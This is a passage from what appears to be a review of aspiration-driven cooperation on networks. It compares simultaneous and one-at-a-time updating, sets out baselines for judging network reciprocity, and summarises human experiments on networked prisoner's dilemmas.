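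Li and Guan also derived an equation that reproduces the high cooperation and the sharp drop. It treats a player's four neighbours as random draws from the population, so it excludes clusters. For α = 0.5 and low r, the equation predicts nearly full cooperation, which a fixed lattice cannot reach when it starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 0.75 and almost never switches at β = 100, and its neighbours have no reason to stop cooperating. About 16 percent of the population are defectors of this kind at the start, so cooperation cannot rise above 84 percent. These defectors would have switched if they had met new partners every time.

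## Whether players update together or one at a time

Even when noise is low enough for payoffs to matter, the same rule on the same lattice can produce full cooperation or a cooperation level below one half, depending on when players revise. Wu and Rong ran the aspiration rule on the same lattice and at the same noise as before (κ = 0.1), once with all players revising simultaneously and once with one randomly chosen player revising at a time. They used the weak prisoner's dilemma and three versions of the donation game with b − c = 1. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and they averaged the last 3,000 over 20 runs.

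When players updated simultaneously, cooperation rose to 100 percent, as described earlier, and intermediate aspirations also raised cooperation in the weak prisoner's dilemma. When players updated one at a time, the share of cooperators stayed below 50 percent at every aspiration level between 0 and 1, and was lowest at moderate levels. A separate calculation that tracks clusters of five neighbouring players updating one at a time reproduced the drop.

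### Inside a patch of defectors

The donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1 shows where the difference comes from. Suppose players aspire to 0.2 per neighbour, for a total target of 0.8.

| Player | Payoff | Chance of switching when it revises |
|---|---|---|
| Defector with four defecting neighbours | 0 | 99.97% |
| Cooperator with four cooperating neighbours | 4 | almost 0% |
| Cooperator with four defecting neighbours | −0.4 | almost 100% |
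| Defector with one cooperating neighbour | 1.1 | 4.7% |

If all the players in a lattice of defectors revise at the same time, nearly all of them switch to cooperation and then earn enough to keep cooperating, as in the block of defectors described earlier. Even a cooperator next to one of the few who didn't switch earns 2.9, well above the target, so cooperation stays at 99.97 percent.

If players revise one at a time, the first to switch to cooperation earns −0.4. Its four neighbours each earn 1.1, so they are satisfied and will probably go on defecting. At its next turn, the lone cooperator almost certainly returns to defection. Its neighbours are then dissatisfied again, and one of them tries cooperating, with the same result.

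Wu and Rong give a slightly different explanation, that clusters of defectors are stable under one-at-a-time revision because the defectors inside have little incentive to change. This is wrong by their own switching formula. A defector surrounded by defectors earns 0, which is below any positive aspiration, so its chance of switching is always more than one half, and here it is 99.97 percent. They are right that a lone switcher soon goes back. Cooperation stays low because each switch to cooperation satisfies up to four neighboring defectors but leaves the switcher worse off.

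A cooperator in this example needs two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied, since one gives it only 0.7. If each player's four neighbours were drawn at random from the population in every round, switches into and out of cooperation would balance when about 32 percent of players cooperated, and the population would settle there whether players updated together or one at a time. Simultaneous updating therefore does little to promote cooperation among players whose surroundings differ. It helps when many players who interact with one another are dissatisfied in the same round, as they are inside a patch of defectors on a fixed lattice.

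Updating together and updating one at a time no longer gave conflicting results when Wu and Rong added a third action, extortion, which guarantees a player a larger surplus than its partner. With b = 1.6 and c = 0.6, an extortioner earns 1.1 from a cooperator, who still earns 0.73, and two extortioners earn nothing from each other. A cooperator with four extortioners as neighbours therefore earns 2.93. This exceeds its target of 1.2 at an aspiration of 0.3 per neighbour, so it keeps cooperating without needing anyone else to switch at the same time. Cooperators and extortioners formed a checkerboard, and intermediate aspirations raised cooperation with both timings.

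### Synchrony without a network

In the well-mixed version of Wu and Rong's game, simultaneous revision can raise cooperation without a network. Everyone using the same action earns the same payoff, so whole groups become dissatisfied together. The same happens in the noiseless prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5, P = 0 and an aspiration of 0.6. If half the players cooperate at the start, cooperators earn 0.25 and all switch, while defectors earn 0.75 and stay. Everyone now defects and earns 0, so everyone switches to cooperation. They then all earn 1, and nobody switches again.

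When players update one at a time, this population settles at the 40 percent calculated earlier. The next table makes the same comparison for other starting shares.

| Cooperators at the start | Revising together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 40% |
| 30% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

If 10 percent of players cooperate at the start, everyone is dissatisfied and switches, which brings cooperation to 90 percent, where everyone is satisfied. A population that starts at 30 percent goes to 70, then 0, then 100. When all players revise at once, this population never settles below 73 percent cooperators, the level at which cooperators are satisfied.

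In *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, by contrast, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues conclude that both timings have the same mean-field description (the equation for the average share of cooperators) and reach the same large-scale state. In the case they discuss, where everyone is dissatisfied, simultaneous revision makes the share of cooperators alternate around one half, while one-at-a-time revision brings it there directly.

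That is true when the aspiration exceeds T, because then nobody can be satisfied, but it fails at lower aspirations. At α = 0.9, which is in the range they discuss, a population that starts with 10 percent cooperators and revises together moves to 90 percent cooperators. Cooperators then earn 0.85 and are dissatisfied, while defectors are satisfied, so cooperation falls to 0. It then rises to 100 percent and stays there. When players revise one at a time, cooperation ends at 50 percent.

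### How complete the synchrony has to be

Real populations may fall between the two extremes. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) argues for studying intermediate timings because neither extreme is clearly more natural in models of physical systems. The well-mixed example shows how much the intermediate cases can differ. Suppose a random fraction of players revises in each round while the others keep their action, and the population again starts evenly split with an aspiration of 0.6.

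| Share revising in each round | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 100% | settles at 100% |
| 90% | settles at 86% |
| 80% | settles at 74% |
| 50% | alternates between 25% and 50% |
| 10% | stays between 36% and 42% |

In this example, high cooperation requires about 79 percent of players to reconsider in the same round. When more do, the rebound from low cooperation takes the population past 73 percent cooperation in one step, and everyone is satisfied. If fewer do, the rebound falls short, the cooperators are dissatisfied again, and cooperation drops back.

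### Fort and Viola's lattice

Fort and Viola also tried updating players together and one at a time, using win-stay, lose-shift players and no noise apart from coin flips to break ties. In their game, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors lose 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains τ and the cooperator loses τ. Players are satisfied if their total payoff is above zero.

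With four neighbours per player and τ below 3, 48.5 percent of players cooperated when everyone revised together and about 34 percent when they revised one at a time. With τ above 3, the shares were 28 and about 23 percent. Fort and Viola did not simulate a well-mixed population, but the same steps as before give its outcome. If half the players cooperate at the start and everyone revises together, cooperation falls to 0 and then rises to 100 percent for any τ above 1. If they revise one at a time, it settles at 1/(1 + τ).

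| τ | Lattice, together | Well-mixed, together | Lattice, one at a time | Well-mixed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 48.5% | 100% | 34% | 43% |
| 2.5 | 48.5% | 100% | 34% | 29% |
| 5 | 28% | 100% | 23% | 17% |

When all players update at the same time, the lattice cuts cooperation by roughly half or more. At τ just above 1, Fort and Viola found 56 percent cooperation with eight neighbours and about 80 percent with twelve. This fits the reading that players with more neighbours have more similar experiences, so larger groups become dissatisfied together, as in a well-mixed population.

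When players update one at a time, the gap in cooperation between the lattice and a well-mixed population is smaller, and its sign depends on the temptation τ. The lattice lowers cooperation at τ = 1.3 and raises it at τ = 2.5 and τ = 5. In a well-mixed population, a small minority of cooperators can satisfy every defector when τ is high. On the lattice, some defectors have no cooperating neighbour, so they stay dissatisfied however high τ is and keep trying cooperation.

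This is a modest form of network reciprocity, because cooperation is higher on a fixed network than in a well-mixed population. The increase does not come from clusters that protect cooperators, however, and the resulting shares of cooperators are all well below one half.

### When two players revise together

Simultaneous updating can involve as few as two players. In Mossel and Roch's model, from *Slow Emergence of Cooperation for Win-Stay Lose-Shift on Trees*, each link has its own random clock. When a clock rings, the two players joined by that link play one round and then both apply win-stay, lose-shift to the result. Two defectors both become cooperators, a cooperator and a defector both end up defecting, and two cooperators stay as they are.

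Full cooperation is the only state the population cannot leave, so any finite connected network eventually reaches it, but the time this takes depends on the network. Mossel and Roch cite earlier proofs that a ring of n players takes time of order n log n at most, while the time for a well-mixed population grows at least as fast as 1.1ⁿ. For 500 players, 1.1ⁿ is about 5 × 10²⁰.

The delay in the well-mixed population is easy to derive. If a share x cooperates, a random pair consists of two defectors with probability (1 − x)² and adds two cooperators. A mixed pair turns up with probability 2x(1 − x) and removes one. The expected change is

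2(1 − x)² − 2x(1 − x) = 2(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

which is positive below one half and negative above it. The population therefore hovers around 50 percent, and it reaches full cooperation only after a very long run of luck. When defectors are rare in a well-mixed population, they nearly always meet cooperators, and each such meeting creates another defector. On a ring, a new defector appears beside the one that caused it, so the two are likely to meet again soon, and that meeting turns them both into cooperators.

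Here the network matters a great deal for players who copy nobody, but having few links per player does not guarantee that cooperation emerges quickly. Mossel and Roch proved that cooperation also takes exponentially long to emerge on certain trees, in which each player in a chain has many neighbours with no other links. Each player in the chain forms a star with these neighbours, and defection persists in the star for a long time and spreads from it to the next.

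The model differs from the standard rule in two ways that both help cooperation. Players judge a single meeting instead of an average over all neighbours, and two players who are dissatisfied with each other change at the same time.

### Timing when players copy

Researchers disagreed about the effect of update timing under imitation long before Wu and Rong's work. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's lattice games with players updating one at a time, and the cooperation Nowak and May had found disappeared. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that spatial structure still helped cooperators in various other settings.

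Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, settled most of the question by covering far more games. They simulated 10,000 players with eight neighbours each, fixing R at 1 and P at 0 and testing every combination of 41 values of S and 41 values of T. They ran four copying rules with players updating together and one at a time, gave each timing the same total number of revisions, and averaged 100 runs for every combination.

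- Under proportional copying, and a version of it in which players check all their neighbours, the two timings gave nearly the same results.
- Under a rule in which players pick a model in proportion to its payoff, some differences appeared.
- Under follow-the-best, the important differences were mostly confined to snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Huberman and Glance's game sits in that region.

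In their later review, Roca and colleagues conclude that an effect of timing is "the exception rather than the rule". Under proportional copying, even the path over time was almost the same for both timings when they counted time in revisions per player. Timing also made no difference in the win-stay-lose-learn model. In more recent theory, *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) derives conditions for cooperation under both timings and finds that they can have the same form.

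Whether players update together matters more under aspiration than under imitation, because a dissatisfied player can switch without a cooperator to copy. An imitator deep inside a patch of defectors has only defectors to copy, so it keeps defecting whether or not its neighbours revise at the same time. Imitators change strategy only along the patch's borders, where it matters little whether they move in one step or several. Under aspiration, the players inside the patch are the most dissatisfied on the lattice and switch readily. Simultaneous revision can therefore convert the whole interior at once, which no copying rule without mutation can do.

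An unusual copying model supports this explanation. In *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations*, Wardil and da Silva (2010) let each player use a different action against each opponent. A player may copy the action that a higher earner uses against it, and it then switches to that action in its own worst interaction. This rule never destroys mutual cooperation. Half of all actions were cooperative at the start, so a quarter of the interactions began as mutual cooperation.

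When players revised one at a time, cooperation stayed near that quarter. When they revised simultaneously, it eventually reached 100 percent, because two players who defect against each other can both switch to cooperating in the same round. A player who switches alone is exploited and switches back. Cooperation rises slowly, and the wait before it starts to rise grows with the population, so in a very large population the two timings give similar results for a long time.

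Synchronous updating may not always lead to more cooperation. *An Evolutionary Game With the Game Transitions Based on the Markov Process* (2025) describes a model in which the game changes over time. On both networks tested, cooperation was higher when the intervals between a player's revisions varied at random than when they were fixed.

### Near coin-flipping, timing drops out

The theorem of Zhou and colleagues assumes one revision at a time, but its formula for the share of cooperators also holds to first order when everyone revises together. At β = 0, each player cooperates in the next round with probability one half whatever it did before, so its neighbours' choices are like independent coin flips with either timing. For small β, the share of cooperators in the next round is the average of a cooperator's chance of staying and a defector's chance of switching, because half the players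 are in each group. That average equals the first-order formula on any network with averaged payoffs. Timing can therefore explain disagreements only among studies with low noise. Among these, players all revised at once in Chen and Wang's study and in Takesue's, but one at a time in Li and Guan's.

### Which timing fits which population

In laboratory games, all players normally choose, learn the result and can change their choice in each round, so simultaneous revision is the natural starting point. But some players may repeat a choice out of habit or inattention, which in effect means they are not revising. In the well-mixed example, the jump to lasting cooperation fails if more than about a fifth of the players do this. The jump would be easy to recognise in data, because cooperation would collapse almost completely just before it became almost universal.

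Modellers of animal populations often choose the timing by whether generations overlap. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* uses simultaneous updating for populations whose generations do not overlap, such as insects that all die before the next year's brood hatches, and one-at-a-time updating for populations whose generations do. That reasoning suits models in which updating represents reproduction, but it is less useful for aspiration dynamics, in which an individual changes its behaviour during its life. Huberman and Glance's argument that a simulation should not synchronise individuals who act without a common clock applies more directly. By that argument, Wu and Rong's one-at-a-time results, in which cooperation stays below one half, are the better guide to animals that adjust their behaviour independently.

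Designers of software agents choose whether the agents update together or separately. Programs that all run at the same scheduled time, or that wait for a shared round to close, update together. Programs that respond to messages as they arrive update separately, or in pairs if an exchange prompts both sides to reconsider, as in Mossel and Roch's model. A designer could get win-stay, lose-shift agents to cooperate by having them update on a common schedule, but a delay that puts a quarter of them off schedule could undo that cooperation.

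Whether players act at the same time within the game is separate from whether they revise their strategies at the same time. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) reports conditions under which acting at different times inhibits cooperation. Models of aspiration on networks usually leave this possibility out, because they assume that all neighbours' current actions count towards a player's payoff when it revises.

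## What is measured and what it is compared with

Studies with the same noise and the same timing can still seem to disagree, because researchers use "promotes cooperation" for at least three findings:

- cooperation is the more common action in the long run;
- cooperation ends above a reference level, usually 50 percent or the share that cooperated at the start;
- cooperation is higher on the network than in a well-mixed population that follows the same rule.

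Only the comparison with a well-mixed population tests network reciprocity. On Fort and Viola's lattice, with τ = 5 and players revising one at a time, 23 percent of players cooperate. The lattice seems to hurt cooperation if the baseline is one half, but to help it slightly if the baseline is the 17 percent who cooperate in a well-mixed population.

### Other yardsticks

Agents who choose by coin flip cooperate half the time, so 50 percent is the natural reference for a theorem about small β. Zhou and colleagues use it, as do Foster and colleagues for their upper bound on copying rules. Under copying rules, the long-run share of cooperators is independent of the starting state only if the model includes mutation. Foster and colleagues use mutation rates between 0.001 and 0.1.

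Kroumi's 1/N criterion is whether a lone cooperator takes over the population with probability above 1/N, not whether cooperators are in the majority. In a population of 1,000 the threshold is 0.1 percent, so selection "favours" cooperation even if a lone cooperator takes over 0.2 percent of the time and otherwise dies out.

The starting share of cooperators is a less stable reference. In Wu and Rong's two-action games, half the players cooperate at the start. When they add extortion as a third action, each action starts with a third of the players, and they count cooperation as promoted once its share exceeds one third. Compared with the starting share, a final share of 40 percent would be an increase in the three-action game but a decrease in the two-action games. At low noise the starting share may also persist, as it does on any network in the prisoner's dilemma of Aguilar-Janita and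 colleagues when the aspiration is below −0.5.

Some papers keep the population structure fixed and vary the update rule. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* concludes that aspiration promotes cooperation, meaning that the share of cooperators rises with α in a well-mixed population with little noise. Perc and Wang vary how players choose whom to copy, and find a gain in cooperation that hardly depends on the noise. Both results are sound, but because the population structure is fixed, neither measures what the network contributes.

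### The baseline that lattice studies leave out

When players revised one at a time, Wu and Rong's lattice had fewer than 50 percent cooperators at every aspiration level. That matches the ranking in the theorem of Zhou and colleagues, although β = 40 is far outside the range the theorem covers. This result does not show whether the lattice raised or lowered cooperation, because Wu and Rong did not simulate a well-mixed population.

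Balancing the flows into and out of cooperation gives the missing figures. The next table lists them for their donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, in large populations where players revise one at a time. One column is for a well-mixed population, and the other is for a population in which each player meets four partners, drawn afresh from the whole population whenever that player revises.

| Aspiration per partner | Well-mixed | Four random partners |
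|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 48% |

Every figure is below 50 percent even without a network, so a lattice result below 50 percent is to be expected whether the lattice promotes cooperation, reduces it or has no effect.

The difference between the columns can also mislead. Neither population has lasting ties, yet having only four partners raises cooperation by 16 points at an aspiration of 0.3 and lowers it by 3 at 0.5. At 0.3 the target is 1.2 for four partners. A defector who meets one cooperator earns 1.1 and will probably try cooperating, while in the well-mixed population every defector earns the average. At 0.5 the target is 2, and two cooperating partners are enough for a defector (2.2) but not for a cooperator (1.8). A lattice with 36 percent cooperators at an aspiration of 0.3 would have more cooperation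 than the well-mixed population but less than the population with four changing partners.

### Averaged and accumulated payoffs

Researchers also differ in how they combine a player's payoffs from its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues average them in their main model, while Wu and Rong sum them. The choice only rescales β on a lattice, where every player has the same number of neighbours, but it changes the model on a network where some players have many more links than others.

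If payoffs accumulate, a player with k neighbours earns k times its average payoff, so the first-order formula gains a factor k:

share of time spent cooperating ≈ 1/2 + (βk/16)(R + S − T − P).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the bracket R + S − T − P is −3. At β = 0.01, a player with two neighbours cooperates 49.6 percent of the time and a player with six cooperates 48.9 percent of the time. With averaged payoffs, both would cooperate 49.8 percent of the time. Better-connected players cooperate slightly less, but the number of neighbours doesn't change whether a player cooperates more or less than half the time, so the condition for cooperation to be the more common action is still R + S > T + P. Zhou and colleagues prove this for the whole population, with each player's contribution weighted by its number of links. At first order, then, a scale-free network and a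 regular one with the same average number of neighbours have the same overall level of cooperation if everyone uses the same switching formula.

The approximation fails first for the best-connected players. For a player with 50 neighbours, it gives a share of 40.6 percent. The share is about 40 percent if that player aspires to 2 per neighbour, but about 36 percent if it aspires to a total of 2, because its payoffs are then so far above its aspiration that the switching formula is no longer nearly linear.

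Scaling the aspiration with the number of neighbours, as Wu and Rong do, therefore matters. The three conventions in use can all be rewritten in terms of averaged payoffs:

| Payoffs | Aspiration | Equivalent rule with averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | α | intensity β, aspiration α |
| Accumulated | kα | intensity kβ, aspiration α |
| Accumulated | α | intensity kβ, aspiration α/k |

If the aspiration scales with the number of neighbours, well-connected players have the same standard as everyone else and apply it with less noise. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, for example, an aspiration of 0.5 per neighbour requires half of any cooperator's neighbours to cooperate. If the aspiration is a fixed total, well-connected players are also easier to satisfy. With a total of 2, a cooperator with ten neighbours needs two of them to cooperate, one with two neighbours needs both, and one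 with a single neighbour can never be satisfied. At low noise, the hubs of a scale-free network would then hardly ever switch strategy.

Accumulated payoffs also confound the comparison with a well-mixed population. With 1,000 agents, each has 999 partners, compared with a lattice where each has four, so the effective β is about 250 times larger and the noise changes together with the network. The baseline has to use averaged payoffs, or a β reduced to match.

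### The main studies side by side

The table covers studies in which players do not copy others. "Rescaled" marks the two models that express noise as θ, and their β values assume α = 0.6. Erdős–Rényi networks are random networks in which the number of links varies from player to player.

| Study | Rule | Network and players | Game | β on averaged payoffs | Timing and payoffs | Compared with | Result |
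|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Standard | Random, regular, scale-free; 1,000 | S = 0, T = 5, P = 1, R varied | 0.01 | One at a time; averaged | 50% | Same turning point, R = 6, on every network |
| *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* | Rescaled | Well-mixed; 10,000 | Prisoner's dilemma, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 | About 2 and above | One at a time; averaged | Starting share, other α | Rises with α at low noise |
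| Aguilar-Janita and colleagues | Rescaled | Random regular, Erdős–Rényi, scale-free; 500 | The same prisoner's dilemma | About 10 and above | Both; averaged | Starting share, other networks | Can be high if all revise together |
| Wu and Rong | Standard | Lattice; 40,401 | Donation game, weak prisoner's dilemma | 40 | Both; accumulated, aspiration scaled | 50% | Up to 100% together, below 50% one at a time |
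| Li and Guan | Standard | Lattice, random regular, small-world; 10,000 on the lattice | Snowdrift | 0.1 and 100 | One at a time; averaged | Other networks | High at low cost, then a sharp drop |
| Chen and colleagues | Switching proportional to shortfall | Newman–Watts; 2,000 | Prisoner's dilemma 3, 0, 5, 1 | Satisfied players never switch | Together; aspiration of 3 per neighbour | More or fewer shortcuts | About 29% throughout |

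Few pairs of results differ in only one choice. Wu and Rong's two sets of runs differ only in timing, and Li and Guan's runs at β = 0.1 and β = 100 differ only in noise. Zhou and colleagues vary only the network structure, but with so much noise that no structure could show an effect. Wu and Rong's runs differ from those of Zhou and colleagues in the game, the network and a factor of 4,000 in β, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

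The two papers closest to a controlled comparison are the well-mixed study and its sequel on networks, by largely the same researchers. They use the same update rule, prisoner's dilemma and three starting shares. They differ in population size, run length and how they handle ties. When a payoff exactly equals the aspiration, the player switches half the time in the well-mixed model and does not switch in the network model. Without noise, this last difference matters only at particular aspiration levels.

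Aguilar-Janita and colleagues conclude from the sequel that cooperation and satisfaction are highest when players with little noise and moderate aspirations revise simultaneously in a structured population. But players in the well-mixed simulations revised one at a time, so the comparison changes both the population structure and the timing of revision. As calculated earlier, simultaneous revision can produce high cooperation at α = 0.6 without any network, so it is doubtful that the structure is responsible.

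The same paper does compare networks with the well-mixed case in two other places. One is the coordination game from the section on noise, where cooperation in a well-mixed population jumps to one half when the noise θ reaches about 0.18. On scale-free networks with four neighbours on average, a population that starts in full cooperation stays near it until θ reaches about 0.1, and this limit rises towards the well-mixed value as the number of neighbours grows. When θ is between the network's limit and the well-mixed one, the network lowers cooperation if everyone starts by cooperating and raises it if everyone starts by defecting.

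The other is a sweep over games that, for α = 0.5, have R = 1, T = 1.5, P = 0 and a varying S. Starting from 10 percent cooperators, cooperation in networks of 100 players at θ = 0.1 peaked well above the levels typical of the well-mixed population. This is evidence that structure can help players cooperate even when they copy nobody. However, the games are prisoner's dilemmas only where S is negative and snowdrift games where S is positive, so the peak cannot be assumed to be a result about the prisoner's dilemma.

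### A comparison that would isolate the network

No published study appears to have compared a lattice, a random network and a well-mixed population in a prisoner's dilemma using the same low-noise aspiration rule, timing and starting state. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) comes close to this design, but for imitation. It places 10,000 players with eight neighbours each on a lattice and on a random regular network, and all of them imitate the best player in their neighbourhood. *Critical Phenomena and Strategy Ordering with Hub Centrality Approach* (2021) uses aspiration updating and varies clustering (how often a player's neighbours are also each other's neighbours) on random regular networks, but in a coordination game.

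Because a small number of partners has an effect of its own, four populations are better than three:

1. a well-mixed population;
2. a population in which each player draws four new partners whenever it revises;
3. a fixed random network with four neighbours each;
4. a square lattice with four neighbours each.

Each step adds one feature: few partners, then lasting ties, then a local neighbourhood in which paths soon lead back to the same players.

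One case in this comparison can be worked out by hand. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5, P = 0, no noise and α = −0.2, defectors never earn less than 0, so they are always satisfied. A cooperator with four partners earns −0.5 if none of them cooperates and at least −0.125 otherwise, so only isolated cooperators switch. The outcome is the same whether players revise together or one at a time.

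| Cooperators at the start | Well-mixed | Four new partners each time | Fixed random network | Square lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 47% | 47% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

With changing partners, every cooperator is eventually matched with four defectors, and cooperation dies out. On a fixed network, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour never stops cooperating. If 10 percent cooperate at the start, the network preserves a few cooperators who would vanish from a well-mixed population. If 50 percent do, the network lowers cooperation by 3 points. The lattice does no better than the random network, because the links among an agent's neighbours have no effect here.

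Higher aspirations, where dissatisfied defectors also switch, can be studied only by simulation. The simulations should cover the whole range of aspirations, because cooperation on a network jumps at particular values and a test at one level could fall on either side of a jump. For this game with four neighbours, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues place the jumps at −0.5 + 0.375n for cooperators and 0.375n for defectors, where n is the number of cooperating neighbours. Raising the aspiration α from 0.6 to 0.65 crosses one of these values, and a single defecting neighbour is then enough to dissatisfy a cooperator. In the well-mixed population, the same change only raises the share of cooperators needed to satisfy a cooperator from 73 to 77 percent.

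The design should include both timings, several starting shares of cooperators, and runs long enough to show whether the starting share still affects the result. To check the code, it should also include a β small enough that the share of cooperators is near one half in all four populations. Even if every player chose by coin flip, chance would move that share over time by about 5 percentage points with 100 players and half a point with 10,000.

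It would also help to record more than the average. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* sorts players by their last two actions into steady cooperators, steady defectors and those who alternate. Doing the same here would distinguish a population split evenly between steady cooperators and steady defectors from one in which everybody switches every round. Counting cooperating neighbours separately for cooperators and defectors would show whether any gain came from clusters. If cooperation were higher on the lattice than in the well-mixed population, but cooperators had no more cooperating neighbours than defectors, the cause would have to be something other than clustering, the classical mechanism.

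## What people do in network experiments

Experiments with human players have made part of the comparison that is missing from simulations of aspiration dynamics. Some participants keep the same neighbours for the whole game, while others get new ones every round. Everyone has only a few partners at a time, so any difference in cooperation comes from lasting ties. Papers on these experiments often call the shuffled groups "well-mixed", although nobody in them plays with everyone.

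### Experiments that found no network effect

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 students into groups of 16 and put each group on a four-by-four lattice whose edges wrap around, so that everyone had four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per neighbour, and mutual defection paid €0.10. A defector facing a cooperator got €0.40, and the cooperator got nothing. Subtracting €0.10 from every payoff gives a donation game with b = 0.30 and c = 0.10.

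In fifteen groups, players kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds, and in ten groups their neighbours were shuffled. Cooperation started at 70.0 percent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 percent with shuffled ones. It then fell in both conditions, with no significant difference between them.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, came closer to Nowak and May's simulations. They placed 169 students on a 13-by-13 lattice with eight neighbours each. The students played a weak prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 7 cents and defecting against a cooperator paid 10. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with shuffled neighbours and 58 with fixed neighbours again. Cooperation began above 50 percent in the first phase and declined for about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20 percent while the neighbours changed. In the last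 phase it restarted at 32 percent and fell to roughly the same level.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), had 1,229 participants. It placed 625 on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Many models of imitation predict that the second kind of network is especially good for cooperation. Participants played the same weak prisoner's dilemma for 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with shuffled ones. Cooperation fell from about 60 to about 30 percent on both networks, along nearly identical curves. Well-connected players did not cooperate clearly more or less than others.

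In both of the larger experiments, people played the shuffled phase after a fixed one, so they had already learned to expect defection. Traulsen and colleagues avoided this problem by having separate groups play each version. The comparison between the lattice and the uneven network also avoids it, because different people played on each.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, had groups of 24 play a public goods game on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network. The shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions.

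### A ring on which fixed neighbours helped

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that these experiments had used the wrong payoffs. They placed people on a ring, linked to one, two or three neighbours on each side. A cooperator paid a cost c of 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received b points. The theory of copying on networks predicts that cooperation succeeds when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours k.

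In their laboratory experiment, 109 participants played 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation held steady when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were shuffled. For a session of average size, their regression estimates imply about 76 percent cooperation in the second half with fixed neighbours and 58 percent with shuffled ones.

They then recruited 1,163 people online for 15 rounds, testing every combination of b/c and k at 2, 4 and 6. Cooperation in the fixed groups started at 60 to 65 percent. Where b/c was above k, it levelled off and was an estimated 53 percent in the last round. Elsewhere it kept falling, to an estimated 36 percent. In shuffled groups with the same favourable payoffs, cooperation was about 42 percent.

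Rand and colleagues also measured clustering as the share of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperate minus the share of a defector's neighbours who cooperate. Clustering was about 14 percentage points where b/c exceeded k and about zero elsewhere. The condition b/c > k still predicted cooperation after they controlled for b/c itself, so people's tendency to cooperate more when b/c is higher does not fully explain the result.

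The next table compares the experiments with that condition. The weak prisoner's dilemma has no b or c, so Rand and colleagues use the general ratio (R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S), which is 17/3 when R = 7, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 0.

| Experiment | b/c or equivalent | Neighbours | Does b/c exceed k? | Did fixed ties help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No | Not tested; shape made no difference |
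| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 5.67 | 8 | No | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes | No |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | Yes | Yes |

The exception is the experiment with the most participants. Rand and colleagues reply that it had only one run on each network, and that its participants were high-school students, who may have experimented more. They offered this explanation after the fact, but theory gives it some support. When cooperators surrounded by cooperators defect spontaneously, they break up clusters, so the benefit has to be larger. Rand and colleagues saw such defections 5.1 percent of the time where b/c exceeded k. They calculate that, at that rate, b/c must be 4.99 rather than 4 when people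 have four neighbours. At 14.1 percent, the rate in their other conditions, the same formula gives a required ratio above 6, which is higher than the ratio in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' game.

What participants see could matter too. In several experiments that found no effect, people did not learn what their neighbours earned, so they could not copy the more successful neighbours. But the experiments by Traulsen, Grujić and Gracia-Lázaro did show payoffs, so missing information cannot explain the whole pattern.

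Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when participants could often revise their links, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. Cooperation failed when they could revise their links only rarely. This effect comes from partner choice, so it provides little evidence about fixed networks.

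### How people decide what to do next

Copying the best-earning neighbour is a poor description of how people choose. In the 2010 lattice experiment, more than 70 percent of choices matched what the most successful neighbour had just done, but Grujić and colleagues found about as many matches when they randomly moved players around the lattice in the data, keeping each player's sequence of choices. There are only two actions and the most successful neighbour is usually a defector, so anyone who defects usually appears to be copying. In the questionnaire afterwards, nobody claimed to have copied the best neighbour. Simulated players who did copy it, on the same lattice with the same payoffs, ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, never with anything near 20 percent.

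*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) repeated the test on data from Traulsen and colleagues. The match rate in those data was about 75 percent, only slightly above chance.

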